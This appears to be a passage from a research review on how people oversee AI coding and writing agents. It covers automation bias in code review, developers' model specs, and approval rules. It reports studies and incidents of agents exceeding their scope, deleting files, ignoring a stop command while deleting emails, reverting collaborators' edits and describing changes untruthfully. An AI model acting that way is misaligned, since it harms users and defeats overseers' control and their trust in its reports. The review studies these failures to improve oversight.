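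If an AI reviewer finds a serious fault and the author abandons the pull request, the review has worked, so a low merge rate doesn't mean that review failed. Some of the "AI reviewers" were security scanners, and GitHub's scanner alone commented on 36 of the 98 AI-only pull requests that people closed without merging.

Chowdhury and Ferdous blame noise, because in 60.2% of those 98 pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments raised anything important. They didn't report the same figure for merged pull requests. If those had a similar share of trivial comments, noise wouldn't explain the difference. A project could test the effect of AI-only review by randomly assigning some pull requests to it and having experts judge whether each merge or rejection was right.

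### Do people look only where the AI pointed?

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in small programs and had 29 developers review the code, most of them in several sessions. The experiment compared 24 reviews of each of three kinds. Developers started from nothing, from a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4), or from a supposedly AI-written review that listed every planted fault. The developers believed that an AI had written this last review.

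| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | List of every planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that drew comments, over all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They found no more of the planted faults, which independent developers had rated as the most serious problems. ChatGPT's reviews already listed 42% of these faults on average, so the developers added few. One serious bug that ChatGPT missed was a program converting numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

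The reviewers still searched for problems themselves. On average they kept 7.1 of ChatGPT's 8.8 points and found about 4.7 of their own, compared with 7.7 for people working without AI. Part of that drop is harmless, because ChatGPT had already listed some of what they would have found. But they also concentrated their comments on the lines ChatGPT had picked out, whereas people working without AI spread theirs more widely and differed more from one another.

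Suppose instead that a person and ChatGPT had reviewed each program separately and then pooled their findings. If the person finds 50% of the planted faults, ChatGPT finds 42%, and their misses are unrelated, together they find

$$1 - (1 - 0.50)(1 - 0.42) = 71\%$$

The true figure would be lower than 71%, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Still, the gap between 71% and the 50% that people reached suggests how much a team may lose by showing the AI's comments first.

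The AI didn't save time either. Even people who received the complete list took about as long as those who received no list, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They also weren't any more confident in the result.

The experiment is too small to treat "no more serious faults" as settled. Given the standard error that Tufano and colleagues report, the effect on the odds of finding a planted fault could be anything from halving them to doubling them. The programs also had at most 528 lines, and a missed bug would have harmed nobody. Current models would find more than 42% of such faults, which would raise the total even if people added nothing. The concern would then be the faults the models miss, because people have to find those without help.

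Two years later, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) cites a controlled study with the same results when it warns against trusting AI-written reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, from the same month, calls for controlled studies of automation bias (the tendency to go along with a machine's judgement) and of fatigue among people who review AI-written code.

Field data can't settle whether an AI reviewer helps human reviewers or replaces them. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), the average number of human comments fell from 0.31 to 0.28 after an AI reviewer was introduced, a change that could easily be chance. Even a clear drop would have been ambiguous, because people comment less when someone else has already made the same points.

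In Newman and colleagues' survey of developers, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made it worse. Yet 46% worried, at least half the time, that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. Developers offered useful remedies for most of their problems with AI review, such as giving it project-specific instructions, but none for this worry. Those who used AI for review also found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't, perhaps because busier reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

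Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own comments. Reviewers couldn't then expect to save time, but the AI's comments hadn't made reviews quicker in the experiment anyway. Andrews's method has the reviewer start from the agent's draft, but it could follow the same order if the reviewer wrote the pending review first and then asked the agent what they had missed.

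## Which designs make people look more closely?

Several designs are meant to keep people from approving work they haven't examined. One shows an AI's review only after a person has written their own. Others alter what people decide on, what information comes with a change, or who reviews it. The best way to test such a design is to randomly assign people to work with or without it and count the faults they catch.

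| Design | What supports it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer decisions on larger units | Usage data, and one experiment with unclear results | Some problems appear only in the finished work |
| Evidence attached to a change | A survey and practitioners' advice | Someone has to check the evidence |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Randomised experiments, mostly outside code review | Time, and worse work under a tight deadline |
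| Labels on machine-written work | Controlled experiments with conflicting results | Unfair distrust, or labels that people stop noticing |
| Rotating reviewers and auditing approvals | Reasoning from reviewers' records | Reviewers who know the code less well, and repeated work |
| Planting known faults | Experiments that used them to measure attention | Deception, and a risk that the fault gets through |

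### Fewer and larger decisions

An agent can ask for approval at a few points where the answer makes a difference, such as when it has a plan, instead of before every command. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands, which suggests they give plans more thought. But fewer requests are not enough. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people who approved or rejected ten actions were no stricter than people who did so for eighteen.

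When a design gives reviewers larger decisions to make, each decision should cover a broader purpose rather than more code. A reviewer can judge a purpose such as "charge each customer only once" in a single decision, but probably can't judge 900 lines of code that way. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, described in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 385 developers reviewing proposed code changes accepted more of the incorrect ones when the code was more complex.

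People can also ignore a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people review an AI's plan together with the draft based on it. Only four read the plan first, while five concentrated on the draft. Even a good plan can't rule out mistakes in work the agent hasn't done yet.

### Evidence that comes with the change

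An agent can reproduce a fault before fixing it and add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The initial failure followed by a pass shows that the change affected the behaviour the test covers, whereas a test that has only ever passed may not check for the fault at all. This works best for bug fixes, because any test of a new feature will fail on code that lacks the feature.

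Screenshots can do the same for visual faults. In *Bring Receipts*, Grebenyuk (2026) describes how an agent fixed a podcast app that showed the elapsed and remaining time on the wrong sides of the progress bar in right-to-left languages. Before-and-after screenshots let a reviewer check the fix in seconds, but Grebenyuk notes that they don't show what else the code change touched.

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* also recommends a test that fails on the old behaviour. It advises reviewers to trace the most important path through the code from input to output, and to ask for smaller pieces if a large change has no plan. GitHub, which sells coding agents, presents this as practical advice, without an experiment comparing reviewers who follow it with those who don't.

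In a survey published in October, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and about those written by AI.

| Answer | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
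| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Run or inspect tests to check complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Stop reviewing if nobody clearly owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reviewers say they use tests more on AI-written code but are less willing to approve a change on the strength of passing tests. This caution is sensible, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may write a test with the same misunderstanding. A test should therefore be more convincing if a person chose the case it covers.

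The practitioners also named the information they most wanted before starting a review. For AI pull requests, 35.6% chose a summary of what the AI had generated and what a person had edited, and 33.9% chose a statement from someone who could explain and maintain the change. For human pull requests, the figures were 11.7% and 16.3%.

These answers may exaggerate how differently people review human and agent work. The human version of each question always came first on the same page, which encourages respondents to contrast the two. People can also be more lenient in practice than they say they are, and reviewers in the AIDev records approved more agent pull requests as they gained experience. Rahman and colleagues argue well for attaching evidence, but they haven't tested whether it leads to better decisions.

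In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 people accepted or rejected code changes after seeing an AI's recommendation with different amounts of explanation. With the fullest explanations, they trusted the AI most but also rejected more of its recommendations. The time they took did not differ significantly. Trust ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether people are checking a tool's work.

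### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people stop and reason before they can continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in 2021 and found that people followed wrong advice less often than they did with ordinary AI explanations. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Those experiments involved decision-making tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about writing or code.

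In research at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on AI-assisted writing. They gave 214 people five tasks, each with a plan and a draft from a language model. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before their final judgement, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if its most important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

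People who answered questions about assumptions overlooked fewer errors than those who answered what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely to judge the work correctly than the group without questions. The results therefore don't show that asking about assumptions works better than asking nothing, although the paper's abstract calls that design the most effective at reducing overreliance.

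People's opinions of the questions were also a poor guide to how well the questions worked. The group that answered both sets found the questions more helpful than the groups that answered one, but did not judge the work significantly better. A team choosing between such designs should count missed errors as well as ask which design people like.

A simpler approach is to have people start the work themselves. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read conflicting documents about a local proposal and write an essay defending a decision. People had a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The table gives their average essay scores, which mainly reflect how many valid arguments they made.

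| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes for the task | 30 minutes for the task |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had ten minutes, those who had to start alone and got the chatbot late did significantly worse than those who had it from the start. When people had thirty minutes, those who got it late did better, although the differences between individual groups at thirty minutes could be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger for the overall finding that the best time to give access depends on how much time people have.

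When people had enough time, getting the chatbot in the last third also made their essays significantly less one-sided than those of people who never had it, though both groups made about the same number of arguments. Those with late access seem to have formed their own view and then used the chatbot to find what they had missed.

Starting alone may also make people feel that the work is more their own. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who came up with ideas before using a language model gave themselves more credit for the result, and the model less, than people who used it from the start.

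In code review, the equivalent is for reviewers to write down what a change should do, or finish their own comments, before opening the AI's review. One reason to try this is that in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who started with ChatGPT's comments concentrated on the lines it had picked out. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) found that software engineers became less engaged as they worked with a coding agent. It proposes cognitive forcing as a remedy but does not test it. If the result from essays carries over, reviewers who are short of time could do worse with this design than without it.

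### Labels on machine-written work

A provenance label records how a piece of text or code was produced, so readers know which parts came from a machine. Readers often can't tell without one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 people were unreliable at recognising machine-generated code. When told where the code came from, participants did more of some kinds of checking and performed better, according to Rahman and colleagues.

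Singh and colleagues also varied whether a label attributed each change to a person or an AI, and found no clear effect on which changes developers accepted.

A label can change people's decisions without helping them judge the code. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, analysed choices by 79 master's students and 14 professionals. Each person saw two possible fixes for each of four security flaws and picked the one they thought was better. The researchers then told them that a human had written one fix and a language model the other, and let them change their choices. In fact, language models had written both.

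People abandoned their choice in 17% of cases when they heard that a model had written it, compared with 6% when they heard that a human had. The difference came from the students. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under either label, but these are too few cases to show that experience protects people from this bias. Some people who switched may have looked again and found a real problem, but the label was not evidence of which fix was better.

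*Who Pays the Review Cost?* also found distrust of AI code. It asked developers whether they would accept changes that had passed automated checks, or ask for more explanation first. For changes meant to tidy code without altering its behaviour, 146 people were less willing to accept the AI's version and 21 were more willing. The gap didn't reliably depend on reviewing experience.

Labels also become less useful as agents write more of the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change. A label marking a passage that no person has read yet would be more useful, because reviewers would know what to do and the label would disappear once they had done it. In documents, Lehmann and colleagues' prototype came close to this by showing an agent's text in teal until someone approved it. The label experiments described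 here all used code, so people may respond differently to labelled prose.

### Rotation, audits and planted faults

If reviewers become less careful after many harmless changes from the same agent, a team could give that agent's work to a different reviewer after a set number of approvals. This would also spread knowledge of the code. But the new reviewer will usually know the files less well and may miss problems the previous one would catch. Rotating reviewers would do little about overload, since the next person may be just as busy.

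In an audit, a second person reviews a random sample from a long run of approvals without seeing the first verdict. This would help show whether more faults get through as reviewers approve more, which Yu and colleagues' data couldn't establish. Unlike rotation, which is meant to prevent lapses in attention, an audit tests whether those lapses matter. Each audited change needs a second review, so most teams could check only a small share.

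Researchers can measure attention more directly by planting known faults, as Anthropic did with its testers' permission prompts. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 55 programming students whose editor suggested one line of code at a time. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as one that made a counter go down when it should go up. A student who accepted a wrong line failed the check.

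Students who accepted more suggestions with the tab key tended to fail more checks (a strong correlation of 0.73). This is partly automatic, since someone who accepts everything also accepts the wrong lines. Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to fail fewer checks, but only weakly (−0.26). Passing the checks was only weakly related to finishing the programming task well.

The students didn't know about the planted errors, and Hutchison and colleagues didn't test whether planting errors makes people more attentive. Reviewers might well look more closely if they were told that some changes contain planted errors. An experiment could tell only half the reviewers and compare how many other errors each group finds.

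A team would need many planted faults to learn much about a reviewer. If a reviewer catches a share *p* of *n* planted faults, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a reviewer catches half of 10 planted faults, the margin of error on their catch rate is 31 percentage points in either direction. With 100 faults it is about 10 points, so planting faults suits whole teams better than individuals. The software must block any change that contains a planted fault, even if a reviewer has approved it, and reviewers should know in advance that the team plants faults.

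### A 900-line change with three decisions

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. When the bank's reply gets lost, the shop's software treats the payment as failed and retries it. A developer asks an agent to fix this, and the agent produces a 900-line pull request.

| Part of the change | Lines | How the team checks it |
|---|---|---|
| New payment code | 60 | Reviewer reads all of it |
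| Change to the payment database | 40 | Reviewer reads all of it |
| 40 places that now use the new payment code | 320 | Automated checks |
| New tests | 480 | Reviewer reads those that cover lost replies |

In an ordinary review, the reviewer gets all 900 lines at once and makes one decision, whether to approve them. The reviewer makes three decisions in the redesigned review.

The reviewer first decides whether the agent has chosen the right fix, before the agent writes any code. Before opening the agent's plan, the reviewer writes down what should happen if the bank has taken the money but its reply never arrives. The customer should pay once and the order should go through. The agent's plan meets this requirement by giving every payment an ID, so that the bank can recognise a repeated request. If the agent had planned only to stop retrying, some customers would have paid without getting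 their order, and the reviewer would have sent the plan back.

The second decision is whether the new payment code works. The agent turns the reviewer's case into a test, which produces two charges on the old code and one on the new. The reviewer then reads the 60 lines, following one payment from the first attempt to the retry, and writes comments before seeing any from an AI reviewer. They might ask what happens if two retries arrive at the same time, which the agent's test doesn't cover.

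The third decision is whether to run the database change on real customers' records, where a mistake could be hard to undo. The agent first runs it on a copy and reports the number of payments and their total value before and after. It also shows how to reverse the change. The reviewer reads the 40 lines and decides whether this is enough to go ahead.

The other 800 lines still need checking. Automated checks can confirm that no part of the shop still uses the old payment code and that the agent hasn't removed or weakened existing tests. The tests should also make a payment through each of the 40 changed places, because a person who reads only a few of them is likely to miss a mistake. If two of the 40 pass on the wrong amount, someone who reads ten at random has only a 44% chance of seeing at least one of the mistakes.

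The team also has to decide who picks the three decisions. If the agent picks them, the reviewer may look only where the agent points. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* proposes an agent that rates how likely a change is to cause faults, using signals such as which files have had many faults, and gives reasons the reviewer can check. Grebenyuk adds a script that can raise the agent's risk rating but never lower it, for instance when a change touches purchases. In the shop, a similar rule could require a person to read any change to payment code or customer records, however the agent rates it.

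This review would take longer than a quick approval, and concentrating on 100 lines could make a reviewer more likely to miss something in the other 800. To find out whether it is worth the extra time, the team could plant faults throughout large changes, randomly assign each change to the old or new format, and compare how many faults reviewers catch with each.

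## How should the agent behave when it shares the work?

The agent's behavior while working partly determines how much a reviewer has to catch. An editor may allow an agent to change any paragraph, but the agent's training largely determines whether it touches the ones nobody mentioned. In joint work, a good agent stays within the task and preserves its partner's edits. It asks when a choice belongs to the person and stops when told to. Afterwards it describes its changes truthfully, including side effects such as a file it deleted or an email it sent. This matters even when the agent has broken one of the other rules, because a person can undo an unrequested change only if they know about it.

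### What the developers publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all sell agents, and all three have published documents on how their models should behave.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires the agent and the user to share a clear "scope of autonomy". This scope covers the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must pause. A product setting can establish the scope, for example when a user turns on automatic code changes and then asks for a bug fix. The agent can also propose one. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent lists the dates, the hotel's location and a $4,000 budget before booking anything.

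Once the user and the agent have agreed on a scope, the agent must keep to it, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would give a much better result, the agent has to ask for it. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that people must confirm trivial actions, since this could teach them to approve everything automatically.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced this version with one organised around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Users can now explicitly override the rule on limiting side effects, which neither they nor developers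 could do before. The new version adds that the model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. It also has an example in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying if the bank details have changed, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which Mowshowitz describes as more concerned with character and virtue than with rules of action. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* quotes the constitution's preference for "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on an assumption. It distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by looking something up from questions of preference or intent, which only the user can settle. Anthropic also trains Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing.

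Microsoft intends Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, to guide its own models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). For example, if a coding agent could make a test pass only by editing an off-limits file, it would have to report that it had failed.

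The companies differ more in emphasis than in substance. OpenAI expects the most initiative, since it wants agents to fill in missing details while controlling side effects. Anthropic trains Claude to lean towards pausing, and Microsoft would accept an unfinished task to preserve control. When the user seems to be making a mistake, OpenAI wants the model to warn them and then respect their decision. Anthropic's list also includes declining to proceed. Microsoft's rule about failing a task covers obstacles rather than disagreements, so it gives little guidance here.

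These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match the Spec. OpenAI reports that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance in its own tests. That score covers the whole Spec, so it doesn't show how well the models follow the rules that matter most in a shared document.

### A typo and a wrong date

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct "questionaire" in the opening paragraph of a survey plan. Two paragraphs later, where the user is typing, the plan contradicts itself by saying that the survey starts on 1 June, runs for six weeks and ends on 30 June.

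The agent should correct the spelling and leave the dates alone. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the dates are outside the agreed scope, however useful a correction would be. Anthropic's distinction gives another reason, because only the user knows whether the start, the length or the end is wrong, unless another document settles it. The user may also be partway through rescheduling the survey and about to change the end date, in which case the agent's correction would overwrite their work.

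Saying nothing about the dates would also be wrong, but the agent doesn't need an answer to finish its task, so it has no reason to interrupt. It can correct the typo, wait until the user stops typing, check that the dates still conflict, and then write something like "I corrected the spelling of 'questionnaire'. The plan has the survey ending on 30 June, but six weeks from 1 June runs into mid-July. I haven't changed the dates." A private reply is probably better than a comment that the user's colleagues can see.

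Nothing prevents the agent from correcting the typo, so Microsoft's rule hardly matters here. It would matter if the user had also asked for new dates and the editor had locked the paragraph while they typed. The agent should then report that it couldn't make the change rather than get around the lock by replacing the whole document.

If the user says the dates are fine, the agent should drop the subject. If the user then asks it to email the plan to 500 households, it can reasonably ask one more question before sending, because an email can't be taken back. Anthropic's wording might allow Claude to decline, but refusing over a date the user has already confirmed would be hard to justify.

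A broader request would give the agent more freedom. If the user had asked it to get the plan ready to send, it could have corrected every spelling mistake without asking. The same distinction applies to code in the rubric from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), where "fix the build" gives an agent more latitude than "fix this test". Under the rubric, clearly disclosing an extra change and explaining how to undo it also counts in an agent's favour, but only when the change is reversible. By that standard, the agent still couldn't send a corrected plan and mention the new date afterwards.

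### Do agents stay within the task?

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents given harmless tasks would take actions nobody had authorised, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it did in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the researchers removed that statement. Removing it raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model they compared. They conclude that a test which spells out the limits measures whether an agent can follow written limits, rather than whether it can work them out for itself.

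The software around the model also matters. The study covered four products and about 7,500 runs, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which let the agent work freely, had much higher rates than OpenHands, which asks before it continues. Some apparent good conduct may therefore come from the interface rather than training.

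Yang and colleagues found that stating the scope had the same effect, but they treated it as a remedy. The table gives their results for 128 tasks per agent.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with out-of-scope changes, original request | 13 (10%) | 54 (42%) | 24 (19%) |
| Tasks with out-of-scope changes, scope stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct final result, original request | 25% | 34% | 21% |
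| Correct final result, scope stated | 94% | 99% | 49% |

With the original requests, Claude Code got the wrong final result in about 96 tasks but made out-of-scope changes in only 13, so most of its failures must have had another cause. The scope statement, which came from the benchmark's answer key, fixed most of those failures too, probably because it told the agent what to change as well as what to leave alone.

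A test of the finished task can also miss overreach. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents that appeared to complete their coding tasks made unintended changes inside functions in up to 59% of cases and altered surrounding code they should have preserved in up to 21.5%. On file-management tasks, they modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases. These are the highest rates the researchers observed, so typical rates are lower. Agents rarely changed how other code calls a function, the kind of mistake most likely to break something immediately.

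The rates from different tests aren't comparable, because each depends on how much the tasks encourage an agent to do more than it was asked. SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, but the rate in everyday tasks may be different.

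Records of real work give a better idea of how much overreach bothers people. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions and attributes 10.2% of misalignment episodes to the agent doing more than the developer had asked. Some agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it. Others were given a narrow task and added infrastructure or redesigned the architecture. Developers took over in 13.3% of these episodes, a higher share than for any other kind of problem, probably because undoing the extra work is easier than explaining what to remove. But the most common cause of misalignment was failure to follow instructions (36.5%).

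Unrequested changes also take up the reviewer's attention. *AI Coding Tip 042* (Contieri, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to fix one validation rule. The agent does so, but also renames three variables, reformats the file, changes two unrelated rules and rewrites a class. The extra changes might all be improvements, but the reviewer has to find the requested fix among them. Contieri recommends rejecting the whole diff and handling the extras separately.

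Researchers have also begun to test agents while a person is changing the same code, as in SWE-Touch, a benchmark from August cited in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026). Such tests are needed because an agent can stay within its task and still undo its partner's work, as the design agent in Son and colleagues' first study did when it reverted designers' edits.

### Stopping when told

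In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to a real email account. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action without approval. As SmarterArticles recounts, the agent started deleting messages and kept going after Yue told it to stop. Yue couldn't stop it using a phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

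The software had apparently dropped the instruction to wait when it condensed the large inbox to fit the model's working memory. The agent later told Yue that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence of what happened, because a model asked about an instruction can agree that it existed even if the instruction wasn't available when the model acted.

OpenAI's 2025 rules address part of this problem. Every scope must have a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope, and any agents it delegates to must also obey a request to stop. The revised Spec, like Microsoft's draft, requires models to support correction and shutdown. But a model can follow such a rule only if it receives the user's message and still has its instructions. A stop button that ends the program works without either, so a product should have one on every device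 from which people can start the agent.

### When should the agent ask?

Horvitz's scheduling program compared expected costs and benefits before acting, and an agent can choose between asking and guessing in the same way. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, *c* the cost of a wrong guess and *q* the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

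$$(1-p)\,c > q$$

Suppose a wrong guess wastes 20 minutes of the user's time and answering a question takes one minute. If the agent is 90% sure, guessing loses the user two minutes on average, so it should ask. If it is 98% sure, guessing loses an average of 24 seconds, so it should go ahead.

The agent can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the agent offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover them. The agent can also state its assumption and continue, so the user can object but doesn't have to reply. The downside of asking a question is harder to estimate, because it probably grows with each question as people start answering without thinking.

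The formula helps only if the agent can tell how likely it is to be wrong. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask questions, measures this ability in two ways. The trained agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions, and across vague and clear instructions it correctly judged whether a question was needed in 83.95% of cases. The second measure matters because an agent that always asked would catch every vague instruction but also ask needlessly about every clear one. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how often they judged correctly. So the rise in Claude Code's questions on complex tasks, which Anthropic presents as a result of its training, doesn't show that Claude Code asks the right ones.

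Some tests make asking too easy by telling the agent to do it. *ClarEval* (2026) makes clear programming problems vague, for instance by leaving out a detail or removing a constraint, but it also instructs the agent to ask if anything is ambiguous. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an agent instructed to clarify critical details questions a simulated client before building a program. Both tests can measure how well an agent asks when told to, but not whether it would have thought to ask on its own. Qu and colleagues found the same problem in tests that state the scope.

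SWE-Clar scores what the agent learned from the client separately from whether its program works. This is useful because an agent that asks good questions but writes bad code needs a different remedy from one that writes good code that doesn't do what the client wanted.

Other benchmarks make asking look better than it is. To estimate the value of a question, *AM-Bench* (2026) credits the agent with the average result it achieves with complete instructions. This assumes that the agent asked the right question and the user answered it fully, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit than to what would happen with a busy user. HiL-Bench, described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), penalises both needless questions and failures to ask.

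When the agent asks also matters. If it asks about the survey's dates only after drafting 500 invitations, it may have to redo them all. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* notes that the broader benchmarks of long tasks don't vary the point at which the agent can ask. A high score on them may therefore be little evidence that an agent will ask before it has spent hours working from a wrong assumption.

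### Does the description match the change?

A reviewer often reads the agent's description before the diff, and may read little else. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) uses the term *message-code inconsistency* for a description that doesn't match the changes. Language models sometimes make false statements, so an agent might say it added a test when it didn't.

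*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to the changes they made. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents describe individual commits better than people do, but are worse at summarising a whole pull request. Reviewers need the summary more, since it should explain how the changes fit together.

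Similarity is a limited test of truthfulness, however. To calculate it, researchers typically use a model to convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how close the lists are. A description that accurately covers nine changes and omits the tenth could score highly, even if the tenth deleted a security check. "Added a check for empty input" and "removed a check for empty input" would also look similar. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* suggests using low similarity to flag pull requests for closer reading. That is sensible as long as nobody treats high similarity as proof that a description is complete.

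A better test would plant an extra change in the agent's work, or tempt the agent to make one, and record whether the description mentions it. Software can also list every changed file and every command directly from the logs. The agent would still have to explain its changes, but the reviewer wouldn't depend on it for a list of them.

### Should an agent push back?

OpenAI's 2025 Spec compares a good assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely object to a request but respects the user's final decision. The case for speaking up is strong in a shared workspace, because the agent may have read files the user hasn't opened and so may notice a mistake in an instruction that the user has missed. For example, if a developer asks the agent to delete a function that looks unused, but a monthly billing script still calls it, the developer will want to know before the agent deletes it.

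The agent may also be wrong, and an objection takes time to read and answer. People may ignore remarks they didn't ask for, as the writing teams in Lehmann and colleagues' study mostly did. If an agent objects to every word choice, its partner will probably learn to skip its comments, including the one about the billing script.

A persuasive agent creates a different risk, since the autocomplete experiments found that AI suggestions can shift writers' opinions without their noticing. In the revised Spec, OpenAI warns that a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. An open objection avoids this problem because the user can see it and reject it. It is easiest to defend when the user can check it, as with two dates that conflict or a script that will stop working. On questions of taste or political opinion, the agent has less claim to know better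 and should usually wait until the user asks what it thinks.

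## Must a person approve every change?

Even a well-behaved agent sometimes writes faulty code, so every team needs a rule for what may enter its main code. The traditional rule is that someone other than the author approves each pull request. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* dates this rule to the first pull requests in 2008 and credits it with building accountability into software development. The article also predicts that developers "will always own the merge button".

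Some companies now match the level of approval to the risk of the change instead. A spelling correction on a help page might need only an AI reviewer's approval, while a change to how customers pay might need approval from two people. At the software company Rewind, an AI is the only reviewer for a limited set of low-risk changes. Rewind argues in *Review is the bottleneck now* that this frees people to review changes that need more than one human reviewer, such as those affecting how different customers' data is kept separate.

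Companies that sell AI reviewers have also started letting them approve changes. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a reviewer that wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call", but in November 2026 the company launched a product that can. Since September, GitHub has let Copilot's approval count if administrators allow it. GitHub also announced that every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the change is ready for approval. But Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a course for customers, still tells teams to require approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code.

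### How the Claude Code team decides who reads a change

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code, and the Claude Code team uses machines to do most of the code reading. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) argues that asking whether a person read the code is an imprecise way of asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without increasing reverts or incidents.

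A typical change goes through six stages:

1. Before the pull request, Claude runs the tests and other automatic checks. A second agent, which hasn't seen the first one's work so far, reviews the diff.
2. Once the pull request is open, required checks run on several operating systems, and any failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
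4. A classifier rates the change's risk and requires approval from no person, one person or two. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person.
5. The checks run again on the latest main code with the change added.
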